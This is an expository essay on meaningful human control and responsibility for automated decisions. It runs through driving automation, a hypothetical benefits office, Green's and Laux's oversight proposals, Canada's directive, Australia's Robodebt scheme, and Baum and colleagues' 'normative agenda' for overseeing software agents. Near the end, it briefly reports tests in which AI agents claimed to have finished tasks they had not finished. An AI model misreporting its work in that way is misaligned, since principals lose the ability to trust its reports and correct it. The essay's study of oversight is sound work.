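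The third level is social practice, which includes training, licensing and the duties organisations assign to people. If a car's cruise control relies on the driver to take over, somebody has to find out whether real drivers are able and motivated to do so. If they aren't, a new kind of driving licence might help. Making the driver legally liable would not be enough by itself, because liability doesn't make her able to take over.

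### Proximal and distal reasons

"Human reasons" can range from wanting to brake now to wanting fewer deaths on the roads. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) try to make the term usable by sorting reasons by how closely they relate to a system's behaviour. Proximal reasons are close to a single action, such as a reason to slow down or let a pedestrian cross. Distal reasons are more remote, and include plans, values and institutional norms.

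Their example is a dual-mode car, which a person can drive herself or hand over to an autopilot. Baum and colleagues, who use the distinction to set terms for software agents, explain that the autopilot may respond perfectly to each reason to slow down, merge or give way, and still fail to track the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. It might overtake whenever the move is legal and the gap is wide enough. Someone checking each decision would find nothing wrong, but by the end of the trip the driver would have taken far more risks than she wanted.

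Different people tend to supply different reasons. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) places the driver near the proximal end and society, with its values and norms, near the distal end. Legislators and designers can therefore share control of a car without being in it.

### Four properties, applied to hiring

An engineer building a system will still find this abstract. From tracking and tracing, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties that are more practical, which George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Suppose a company uses software to rank 500 applicants for a job, and a recruiter interviews the top 20.

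1. The system has a clearly defined moral operational design domain, and something keeps the system inside it. Car makers already use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated function is supposed to work, such as motorways in dry weather. The moral version adds the situations in which it ought to work. The company might decide that the software may rank people on their qualifications and experience but may not judge gaps in their careers, since many gaps come from illness or childcare. Applications with a long gap would go to the recruiter unranked.
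2. People and the system have compatible representations of each other, the situation and the moral domain. If the recruiter reads a score of 90 as "likely to do this job well", and the software calculates how closely an applicant resembles people the company hired before, they don't match. She will misuse the score even if the software works exactly as its designers intended.
3. People have enough ability and authority to control the outcome, and their responsibility is in proportion to it. The recruiter can answer for how she treats the 20 people she interviews. She can't answer for the other 480 unless she can open their files and move them up the list.
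4. Someone can link what the system does to at least one person who is aware of her responsibility. The company could record who chose the training data and who set the cut-off at 20. Those people would also have to know that a rejected applicant may hold them to account. A name in a log is not enough if its owner has forgotten that it is there.

These properties are easier to inspect than tracking and tracing, but they don't remove the hard moral choices. Somebody still has to decide that the system must ignore career gaps, and an applicant who gained useful experience during one may disagree.

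### Veluwenkamp's objection

"Reason" can mean two things. A motivating reason is the consideration someone believes she is acting on. A normative reason actually counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. If a director wants to refuse families with back payments because she wrongly thinks back payments indicate fraud, she has a motivating reason but not a normative one.

Baum and colleagues discuss the philosopher Veluwenkamp's argument that a system must track normative reasons, because a system that follows whatever its user happens to care about is not under control in the sense that matters. This fits the theory of guidance control. The agoraphobic's fear motivates her effectively, but she lacks the ability to act on the good reason to go outside.

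But many normative reasons may be valid for everyone. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, usually think that anyone has a reason to do what would make the world better. If a self-driving car brakes for a child, the passenger, the engineer and the transport minister all have a reason to want it to brake. The braking shows that the car tracks a good reason, but not whose control the car is under. If the car doesn't brake, the child's parents can say which reason it failed to track and still not know whom to blame. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to prevent responsibility gaps.

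Baum and colleagues reply that a person's role makes the reasons hers. They draw on the philosopher Hardimon, who thinks that obligations come with positions in a social structure. A researcher must follow her university's confidentiality rule because she is a member of the university, and she must make time for students because she is their supervisor. Even if confidentiality ultimately rests on reasons everybody has, the rule applies to her through her role, so a system that follows it on her behalf is following her reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that this reply works only where the system tracks the reasons of somebody with such a role.

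The reply helps, but roles can overlap. The benefits director and the official both have a professional duty to pay families the right amount. A system that pays the right amount tracks a reason that belongs to both of them, so working out who was responsible for what depends mostly on their job descriptions. A defender could instead give up the idea that tracking identifies anyone, and use it only to judge whether a system responds to the right reasons. Tracing would then be used to identify who is responsible.

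Taking reasons to be normative also creates a problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven said that the weapon in the unlawful attack satisfied tracking because it responded to the commander's bad reasons. If only good reasons count, the weapon doesn't satisfy tracking and is outside meaningful human control, even though it does exactly what she wants. She would still be guilty, but defenders of the theory would have to explain why somebody with such complete command of a weapon lacks the control that makes responsibility fair.

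### Attempts to measure control

Calvert says the theory does not yet give enough explicit guidance for use in safety-critical systems. The article describes a model for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control, which gives engineers a score for tracing. A score makes designs easier to compare, but someone has to decide what goes into it.

The attempt closest to a real system concerns Tesla drivers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in 2025 Suryana and colleagues applied tracking and tracing criteria to interviews with 103 users of Tesla's partial automation. They found gaps between what users expected and what happened, and that some users did not follow the protocols consistently. The method identifies where control fails but does not determine whether a car meets the criteria. George and colleagues, who include Suryana,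 also point out that the questions in earlier interview studies were not specifically designed to measure meaningful human control.

In one experiment, 24 people each made eight trips in a driving simulator with automated steering. On every trip, the automation failed without warning and steered toward a motorcyclist. On four trips, the driver and the automation steered together, each sensing the other's input through the wheel. On the other four, the automation gave up control when the driver turned the wheel firmly enough. After each trip, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. Most of the statements corresponded to the properties proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, but none covered the moral domain, which was the same for both kinds of steering.

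As the researchers had predicted, the more the driver and the automation pulled against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her intentions. The researchers had also expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but those who reacted more slowly did, perhaps because a driver who notices the motorcyclist late spends more of the trip thinking that all is well. The researchers present these results as preliminary evidence for their method. The participants were all students and researchers from one university, aged 23 to 36.

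The result for reaction times is a reason not to treat a feeling of control as actual control. Tracking depends on what a system would do if the facts or reasons were different, which a driver may not know. A more direct test would be to change the facts and see what the system does, which is dangerous with a car but fairly easy with a benefits claim.

### Both conditions at the benefits office

Suppose the income limit is €1,500 a month. A family earns €1,200 and receives a one-off back payment of €900. The system adds the two, gets €2,100 and proposes a refusal. It should not report the family's income as above the limit when their regular income is below it. The income rule works like the classifier that responded to snow. It tracks the money that arrived this month, which for most families happens to match their regular income.

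An ordinary accuracy report could easily hide this. If one in 50 of the 100,000 claims a year includes a back payment, the system could get all 2,000 of them wrong and still be right 98 per cent of the time. To test tracking, the office could take a few hundred old files and change one fact in each. Adding a back payment or changing the family's surname should leave the decision the same, while a permanent pay rise might turn a grant into a refusal.

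The office also has to check that the system tracks reasons. The proximal reason is to compare the family's income with the limit, which the system does correctly. The distal reason is the purpose of the benefit, which is to support families who don't have enough to live on, and a rule that counts arrears as monthly income works against it. If parliament later decides to ignore child maintenance when calculating income, and the contractor needs nine months to update the software, the office's decisions will follow outdated reasons until then.

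Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would let the office fix its handling of back payments at any of the three levels. The engineers could add a field for one-off payments. The office could change the system's surroundings by asking about arrears on the application form or having the tax authority label them in its records. Or it could have the software send every file with an unusual payment to an official with the duty and training to judge it. The official would then be part of the mechanism, which would track back payments because she does. At half an hour for each of the 2,000 files, her reviews would take 1,000 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job.

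Tracing fails at the office as well. The engineers understand the income rule but don't expect anyone to hold them responsible for refusals. The director expects to be held responsible but has never seen the rule. The official who clicks "approve" knows that the family may be angry with her, but can't see how the system calculated the family's income. To satisfy tracing, the office could put one manager in charge of the system, teach her how the income rule works and where it fails, and give her the test results and the power to suspend automatic refusals. She would also have to understand that wrongly refused families may justifiably hold her responsible.

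This arrangement is much cheaper than having an official decide each case, and it would probably have saved the family its money. Its weakness is that it can miss unusual cases nobody foresaw. Engineers can change only the facts they think of, and nobody had thought of back payments before the first complaint. The office would still need people to read some files in full, including ones the software did not flag, to learn what to test for.

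The family might also gain little from the manager's understanding. Tracing requires a manager who knows her responsibilities, but it does not require her to take the mother's call, publish the test results or justify to anyone outside the office why the office uses the system at all.

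## The view that institutions should be accountable, not case reviewers

On this view, the leaders of the benefits office are accountable for choosing to use the system, and they must justify that choice before anyone asks who approves each claim. An official may still check the system's proposals, but only if the office has shown that her checks help.

### Three kinds of oversight in 41 policies

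*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 documents that tell governments how people should oversee algorithms, most of them laws or proposed laws. Ten concerned controversial American software that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again or which children are at risk of neglect.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that such a law no longer applies once a human is even nominally involved, so an agency can avoid it by hiring someone to approve the software's decisions without reviewing them. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human review afterwards, but by then the person has already lost her money, and she may not know that she can ask.

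Fourteen documents emphasize that people keep their discretion. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, stresses that its child welfare supervisors are free to depart from the software's score. Green replies that people often override algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges regularly overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release.

The other seven require "meaningful" involvement. None defines it precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information herself. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training.

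Green concludes that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them, and thinks most of the evidence supports this. There are exceptions, such as in Allegheny County, where staff caught many of the software's errors.

### How a reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable

Green's second criticism is that requiring a reviewer makes agencies and the public more comfortable with systems they should reject. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that a commercial risk score might be inaccurate or biased, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so.

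Likewise, Green says that an agency that expects its staff to overrule the software often should improve it or stop using it. Having a reviewer also lets the agency deflect criticism of the software and blame the reviewer if something goes wrong. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it.

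Better reviewers would not remove this second problem. Even if a reviewer corrected every mistake in a facial recognition system, the police would still be using it to watch people who object to being watched. However, Green's survey covers the content of policies, so it does not show how many agencies would have dropped a system if they had been unable to promise a reviewer.

### Green's two stages

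Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, Green would require it to write a report justifying the algorithm and any human oversight the agency proposes. The public or a democratically accountable body would then review the report, and the agency could not start using the algorithm without approval.

The report has to establish whether the algorithm should be used for the decision at all. Some uses should be prohibited however accurate the software is, and Green's candidates include facial recognition and predictive policing. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for the specific task, and outsiders can inspect its code and data. The tests should be stricter when an error can do more harm.

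| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all of the decisions | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |

Comparing a family's income with a fixed limit needs little discretion. As long as the income rule misreads back payments, the office belongs in the top left box, and officials should decide. Once the engineers fix the rule and it passes its tests, the office moves to the bottom left box, where Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. The office could then stop paying people to click "approve". Officials would still decide whether a family's hardship justifies an exception.

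If people and software will work together, the report must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who will use it. The agency would keep monitoring after launch because the way people use an algorithm changes over time.

For the second stage, Green borrows existing procedures. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology, and the council discusses their reports at a public meeting. American federal agencies already publish draft regulations, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them. Green would extend this process to algorithms.

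### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, also favours institutional solutions, but asks what happens if the overseers are incompetent or have bad incentives. He includes both officials who can change a decision before it takes effect and auditors or appeal bodies who can only correct it afterwards. Laux borrows an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who thinks democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections and independent courts, for example, are safeguards in case people in power misuse it. Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI from this idea.

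1. Justification. People with authority over others should have to show that they are fit to use it. The benefits office would test whether its officials catch wrong refusals and publish the results. Laux warns that such figures can look more certain than they are, because people disagree about what counts as a fair outcome.
2. Periodical mandates. An auditor who wants the same client's business next year may go easy on it, so the office would change auditors every few years. A new auditor knows the system less well, which is why Laux would combine rotation with a minimum level of experience.
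3. Collective decisions. Several people are harder to corrupt than one, and their individual errors may cancel out. Three officials could vote on disputed refusals, since Laux thinks that two are usually too few for errors to cancel out. They should probably write down their own answers first, because groups can also amplify a mistake.
4. Limited competence of institutions. "Competence" here means legal powers, which institutions tend to expand. The office should not audit itself, and more than one outside body should know enough to check it.
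5. Justiciability and accountability. People should be able to take failures of oversight to an appeal body or a court. The family could complain about the refusal, and also that nobody had properly checked it.
6. Transparency. The office would disclose whether a person really takes part in decisions, whether her checking tools use AI themselves, and how well she does in tests. Claimants would have to be able to understand what it publishes.

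Laux expects these principles to work better against bad incentives than against incompetence. Rotation may even make competence worse, as with the new auditor.

### The instruments, and Canada's directive

Canada's federal government has turned some of this into rules. Its directive on automated decision-making took effect in April 2019 and, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so a benefits office could not avoid it just by adding an official to approve its system's outputs.

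The process starts with an impact assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The score determines what else the department must do, including a peer review for all but the lowest-impact systems. But a questionnaire can only draw on what people know, so it would have missed the back payments.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the assessment before the system goes into production. Like a public register, publication lets a claimant's lawyer find out that a system exists, what it does and who runs it.

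An assessment on paper can't show whether officials notice the system's errors, so the office also needs to test the officials and the system together. Suppose it gives officials the system's decisions on 400 old claims, 40 of them wrong, with the usual time limit. If the officials correct 10 of the 40 but wrongly overturn 12 good decisions, 42 decisions will be wrong, two more than without their review. In 2022 Green found no policy that required such a test before launch. The contractor can't easily run it alone, because the result depends on the office's workload and staff. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe an uneven division of responsibility under EU law between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them.

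An independent auditor could repeat the test every year on files that the office did not choose. The office's permission to use the system could also expire unless someone renewed it. Canada's directive requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule, but the software can keep running if they don't. If permission lapsed, the system would have to stop, and the office would need enough trained officials to decide claims by hand, or families would go unpaid. One solution is to let only the power to refuse claims expire, while the system continues to grant them.

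Appeals help individual families and provide evidence about the system. If 30 families win appeals about back payments in a month, the office should look for everyone else with the same problem, including those who never appealed. The manager in charge of the system should be able to act on this evidence by suspending automatic refusals without asking the director, whose budget depends on them. Restarting them could require approval from outside the office.

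Canada also puts one official in charge. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), this is the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, or another senior official chosen by the head of the department. The official completes, approves and publishes the impact assessment. This is close to Green's first stage, but no outside body can refuse permission.

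Evidence that departments follow the rules is much harder to find than the rules themselves. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review, contingency planning and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The amendments suggest that the earlier rules were not strong enough, but they do not show how often departments broke them. Published assessments do not show this either, because they are evidence only that someone answered the questions.

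### Robodebt

An Australian government department ran an unlawful debt collection system for more than four years, even though the country had an ombudsman, a tribunal, government lawyers and Cabinet approval for new schemes. The scheme, known as Robodebt, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software took a recipient's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked them to prove that they had not under-reported. If they couldn't, it demanded money back.

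Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the software attributes A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. She appears to have hidden A$13,000. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so she might have needed five-year-old payslips.

Compliance officers had traditionally investigated such discrepancies. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission as finding "no meaningful human intervention" in how the scheme calculated debts and notified people during its online phase. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and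 crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion in total, raised against more than 400,000 people.

Some officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a November 2014 email in which David Mason, an acting director at the Department of Social Services, called the proposal flawed because the law required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight. In January 2015 another manager there said the plan would need new legislation.

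A Cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015, as one of 51 budget proposals for social services. The Royal Commission found that the proposal mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the proposal.

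The later checks failed too. After public criticism, the Department of Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. The scheme resumed after the Ombudsman concluded in April that it complied with the law. The anti-corruption commission found that another official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. Tribunal members rejected averaging in many individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes, but the scheme continued. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts solely from averages, after its Solicitor-General had advised that the method did not comply with the law.

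People who want a person to decide each case can cite Robodebt as evidence. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission as calling the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. An officer who checked payslips would probably have spared many people that harm. But an officer told to apply the average would have sent the same letters, and the method would have been unlawful however carefully the officer applied it.

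Supporters of Green's proposal can say that Australia never tried it. Testing the average against a few hundred people's payslips would have exposed the errors, and publishing the method would have let anyone with irregular work see the problem. This is plausible, but the Cabinet committee that approved the scheme was democratically accountable, and its approval gave little protection because the submission it received left out the facts that mattered. The department also suspended the scheme, then restarted it after an investigation that one of its witnesses had misled. Approval and suspension protect people only if the decision-makers can get information that the agency doesn't control.

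Many of the recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) are meant to provide this. When a proposal goes to Cabinet, any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation should go with it. Departments should publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a public body should have the power to audit automated decisions. Tribunal decisions with wider implications should reach senior officials, and front-line staff should have better ways to report problems. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, and the anti-corruption commission says that those on the budget process and the Ombudsman are now in force. It is unclear whether the recommended measures would stop officials who are determined to hide a problem.

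### Whether an institution can be to blame

If the benefits office wrongly refuses a family's claim, "the office is responsible" could mean that the office itself did wrong, or only that some of its members did. Philosophers disagree about whether an office itself can do wrong.

Suppose three managers must decide whether to launch the system, and the office's policy is to launch if it is both lawful and accurate. The first manager thinks it is both. The second thinks it is lawful but inaccurate, and the third thinks it is accurate but unlawful. If they vote on each question separately, majorities of two to one find the system lawful and accurate, so the office launches it even though two of the three managers think it shouldn't. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Some conclude that an institution can make judgements that do not simply match those of its members, and that it can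 be responsible for them in its own right.

Others think that only people can be morally responsible. An office can't feel guilt, and taxpayers or claimants may end up paying its fines. Blaming an institution can also hide differences between its members. Saying that "the government knew" Robodebt was unlawful doesn't distinguish officials who had seen the legal advice from a Cabinet committee whose papers left it out. The anti-corruption commission examined six people individually and found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct and four had not.

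A practical reply is to assign duties to positions, such as director or chief counsel, so that whoever holds the position has the duty. Canada's directive does this, and Australia's Royal Commission recommended that department heads have a legal duty to ensure that their staff help the Ombudsman. If a department withheld documents, its head would have to explain what she had done to prevent it, and nobody would first have to decide whether a department can be guilty. This also fits Duff's principle that we can judge a person only by the duties she had before the harm.

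This works only if the person in the position has the power and information to carry out the duty. It also means that a director who arrives in the system's third year must answer for its income rule, although nobody can fairly blame her for the decision to buy the system.

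## The view that whoever sets the terms must answer for the results

Several philosophers think that by accepting a role, people can take on responsibility for a system's results, even results they could not have foreseen. This could include a director who takes over the benefits office in the system's third year, even though she did not buy the system. These philosophers disagree about whether she takes on blame and punishment, a duty to put things right, or a duty to explain herself to the people the system harms.

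### Accepting blame in advance

*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) replies to Robert Sparrow, who imagines a military robot that chooses its own goals but can't feel anything. If it killed surrendering soldiers, punishing the robot would be pointless because it can't suffer, and punishing people who did not control it would be unfair. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such robots.

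Champagne and Tonkens don't endorse these weapons either, but they think a general or president could fairly agree, before the robots are deployed, to take responsibility for whatever they do, including things nobody could predict. They call this "blank check" responsibility. That person would also get the praise if the robots behaved well. A ship's captain already accepts something similar, since people can blame her for her officers' misconduct even if nobody can show that she caused it.

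The general's consent is meant to make the arrangement fair. If the army picked a general to blame after the killings, it would be scapegoating her, but a general who knew the risk and freely agreed to bear it has less to complain about. If someone forced her to sign, that person would arguably be responsible instead. Champagne and Tonkens also expect the arrangement to make commanders careful, because a general who faces punishment has good reason to test the robots first. If no general will sign, the army should not use the robots.

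But consent might make it fair to punish someone without making her blameworthy. A mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence does not become guilty of his burglary. Champagne and Tonkens reply that we need not assume people are morally responsible only for what they helped to cause. They say people can create connections by agreement, as they do when they give a word its meaning. However, this shows only that people can agree on whom to punish, not that the person they choose deserves it.

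A person can also sign without understanding what they are signing. The benefits director could sign on her first day without learning how the income rule works. The family would then know whom to complain about, but she couldn't tell them what went wrong.

### Vicarious responsibility

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) looks for the source of the duty in everyday morality rather than in a contract. People often take responsibility for what someone or something else has done, which Goetze calls vicarious responsibility. Parents do it for their children, a dog owner apologises when her dog bites a passer-by, and an employee may apologise for pollution she had no part in.

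Goetze thinks these people are "morally entangled" with whoever did the harm, because it is unclear where their agency ends and the other's begins. The owner raised the dog, but the dog bit someone on its own. Software developers also choose the training data, set the training goals and decide when the system is good enough to use, but can't predict everything it will do. Goetze accepts that none of them may be to blame for a particular harm, but thinks they should still apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation where they can, and change the system. They can also take some credit when the system does well, as parents do for their children.

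At the benefits office, this would give duties to the contractor's engineers, who otherwise might never hear of the family. But Goetze also holds that the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, which is why parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their state. An engineer who sees programming as just a way to pay the rent might then owe the family less than a colleague who takes pride in it, and it seems wrong that people should owe less because they care less. Goetze could reply that being a computing professional matters morally however the engineer feels about it, since professionals are in the best position to anticipate harm. That reply makes the duty depend on the role instead of the person's identity.

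### Answering without being at fault

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and her role already gave her a duty to guard against that kind of harm. This applies even if she did nothing wrong. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability.

The main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver hits a child who runs into the road. He isn't to blame, but all drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people, so if the parents ask him what happened, he owes them an answer. He can say briefly that he did his best and could not have prevented it, but he can't dismiss the accident as bad luck that has nothing to do with him.

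Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who thinks a reason doesn't disappear when we fail to do what it favours. A father who can't take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver can't bring the child back, but he can do the next best thing, which includes explaining himself to the parents. Refusing would show disrespect and hurt them further. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect of the driver, not as a proof.

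Strict answerability resembles strict liability in law because neither depends on fault. But taking proper care is no defence against strict liability, while someone who is strictly answerable can avoid blame by showing that she took proper care.

Many people can be answerable for the same harm. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer programmed a self-driving car to speed up when the road is clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The owner fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but the engineer and the owner must each answer for all of it. A smaller contribution may weaken the duty to answer, but doesn't remove it. Kiener therefore thinks that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few.

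The benefits office could have the same problem. The engineers, the director and the official might each owe the family an explanation, and each might first refer the family to one of the others.

### Writing the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, focus on the principal, the person on whose behalf and on whose terms a system acts. They are mainly concerned with software agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal by themselves. An agent may take dozens of small actions an hour. There would be little point in having one if the principal had to approve every action, but she might discover a harm too late if she only looked at the totals afterwards. Baum and colleagues therefore add "anticipatory oversight", in which she sets the terms before the agent acts and revises them later.

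They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided supervising a machine into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the results. The more a machine does by itself, the less its supervisor can usefully monitor it, so she must put more effort into planning and instructing beforehand and learning afterwards.

The principal writes down her terms in a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content. The benefits office's agenda might include the following.

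- **Purposes.** These are the agent's goals and their order of priority. The office wants to pay every entitled family quickly, but accuracy comes before speed when the alternative is a refusal.
- **Limits of authority.** These determine which actions, tools and data the agent may use. It may grant claims and ask for documents, but it may not demand money back.
- **Considerations.** These are the values, commitments and norms that guide the agent when the rules do not settle a case. The benefit exists for families who regularly have too little to live on.
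- **Triggers for escalation.** These determine when the agent must hand over to a person. An official gets every file with an unusual payment, and a manager gets a warning if refusals rise by a tenth in a week.

An agenda is more than a list of rules because its considerations can have exceptions. A professor's agent might normally decline interview requests from journalists, but it should accept one from an old collaborator who now writes for a newspaper. Nobody could list every exception beforehand, so Baum and colleagues expect the first agenda to be incomplete. Much of its content comes from the duties of the principal's role, but these can conflict. If a student needs help on the day a funder expects a report, the professor has to decide which comes first.

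An agenda has no effect if the agent ignores it. Developers can train the agent to respond to it, build limits into the agent's decision process, or impose limits from outside, such as blocking access to certain files. Baum and colleagues expect a principal to need all three.

### The secretary agent

The main example is a professor who leads a research group and lets an agent sort her messages, draft routine replies, schedule meetings and decline unimportant requests. There is a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a slot that is already taken or a topic that seems minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked the time, so most of the requests it declines are from students. The professor regards supervising them as one of her main duties and would never have chosen this result.

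Suppose the agent receives 100 requests, 15 of them from students, and declines 30, 12 of them from students. It has declined 80 per cent of the students' requests and about 21 per cent of everyone else's. Someone who read the 30 refusals one at a time could approve them all, and would notice the problem only if she sorted them by who had asked.

Confidential work can leak in the same way. The agent sends an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has a good reason to see it, and later to five others with equally good reasons. The professor might have approved sending it to any one of them, but she would not have wanted all six to have it.

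The professor also learns from the pattern that she puts students before journalists, a priority she had never needed to write down. She could now reserve two hours a week for students and have the agent ask her before it declines the same student twice. Baum and colleagues expect inspections to uncover other gaps too, such as cases where the agenda set no priority or where the people affected have a fair objection. They call the process a spiral because each round of writing, acting and inspecting should improve the principal's agenda.

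The benefits office could find the back payments this way. Suppose it refuses 20,000 of its 100,000 claims a year, including all 2,000 that involve a back payment. Those families make 2 per cent of the claims but receive 10 per cent of the refusals. An inspector could spot this without opening a file, but only if the system recorded the type of payment and she thought to sort the refusals by it.

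### Three demands on the technology

Baum and colleagues make three demands on the technology, and argue from each to a feature of the principal's responsibility.

The first is articulability. The principal must be able to express her agenda as reasons that can outweigh one another and have exceptions. A fixed list of rules would not be enough, even if the agent behaved well. Baum and colleagues infer that other people can ask her for the reasons behind her agenda, so her responsibility is initially answerability rather than blame. Her reasons may show that nothing was wrong, or that she has an excuse for what was. If they show neither, people may then blame her.

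Inspectability means that people can compare what the agent did with the agenda, across many actions and in a form they can read. A million justifications that only a computer can process would not help. Baum and colleagues infer that the principal owes her answer to the people whose interests her role requires her to protect. A student who lost supervision can demand an explanation, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined each meeting. The professor might justify or excuse what happened, deny that the agent caused it, or argue that it fell outside her role. If none of these is possible, she should acknowledge the harm or apologise.

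Modifiability means that the principal's revisions reach the agent reliably and soon enough to matter, without retraining it each time. She therefore has another chance to take precautions in every round. Baum and colleagues infer from this that she is answerable even if her agenda was good and she did everything her role required, which makes her answerability strict.

The last inference is the weakest, because a principal's ability to change a system easily doesn't show that she must answer for harm when she had no reason to change it. The technical demands make it easier for her to give a good answer, but the argument that she owes an answer comes from the example of the lorry driver, which involves no agenda or software.

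Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet the three demands. They cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. For high-risk uses, they think people should wait until an agent can meet the demands. So a principal can't do her duty by writing careful terms for a system that won't follow them.

### Who answers when something goes wrong

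The professor's agent can harm people in several ways, and who has to answer depends on what failed.

| What happened | Example | Who must answer | Who is open to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agenda was poor | She left out students, although supervising them is part of her job | The professor | The professor, unless she has an excuse |
| Nobody inspected the results | She wrote a good agenda but did not look at the refusals for a year | The professor | The professor, unless she has an excuse |
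| The technology failed | She put students first, but the agent ignored this | The provider, and possibly the professor too | The provider, if it was at fault |
| Nobody was at fault | She wrote a good agenda and checked regularly, but a confidential draft leaked in a way nobody could have expected | The professor | Nobody |

If she couldn't inspect the results because the agent kept no readable records, that counts as a failure of the technology. The professor and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm, and someone then has to decide whom the student should ask first. Baum and colleagues consider this manageable, because it is easier to organise several responsible people than to find someone to hold responsible when nobody is. They leave open who should pay compensation.

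The EU's AI Act also gives duties to both providers and users. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them, and Baum and colleagues think that writing and revising an agenda could be among these organisations' duties. But under British law, a director who controlled her system only through an agenda would probably still be making solely automated decisions, because the Information Commissioner's draft guidance does not count design work as meaningful human involvement.

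### Shoemaker's objection

The philosopher David Shoemaker would reject the last row of the table. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. If the professor looks back and finds nothing to change in how she makes decisions, she has nothing to answer for. Shoemaker also thinks she is answerable only if she had an opportunity at the time to respond to the reasons against what she did, and she had none if nobody could have foreseen the leak. He says the same of the lorry driver.

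Kiener agrees that the professor needs an opportunity to respond to reasons, but thinks it can come earlier. The driver had no time to see the child and respond, but he was able to check his brakes that morning. The reason to check them was that lorries can kill people, so checking them was already a way of responding to the reason against hitting anyone. The professor likewise responds to the reasons against leaks when she writes rules about confidential work.

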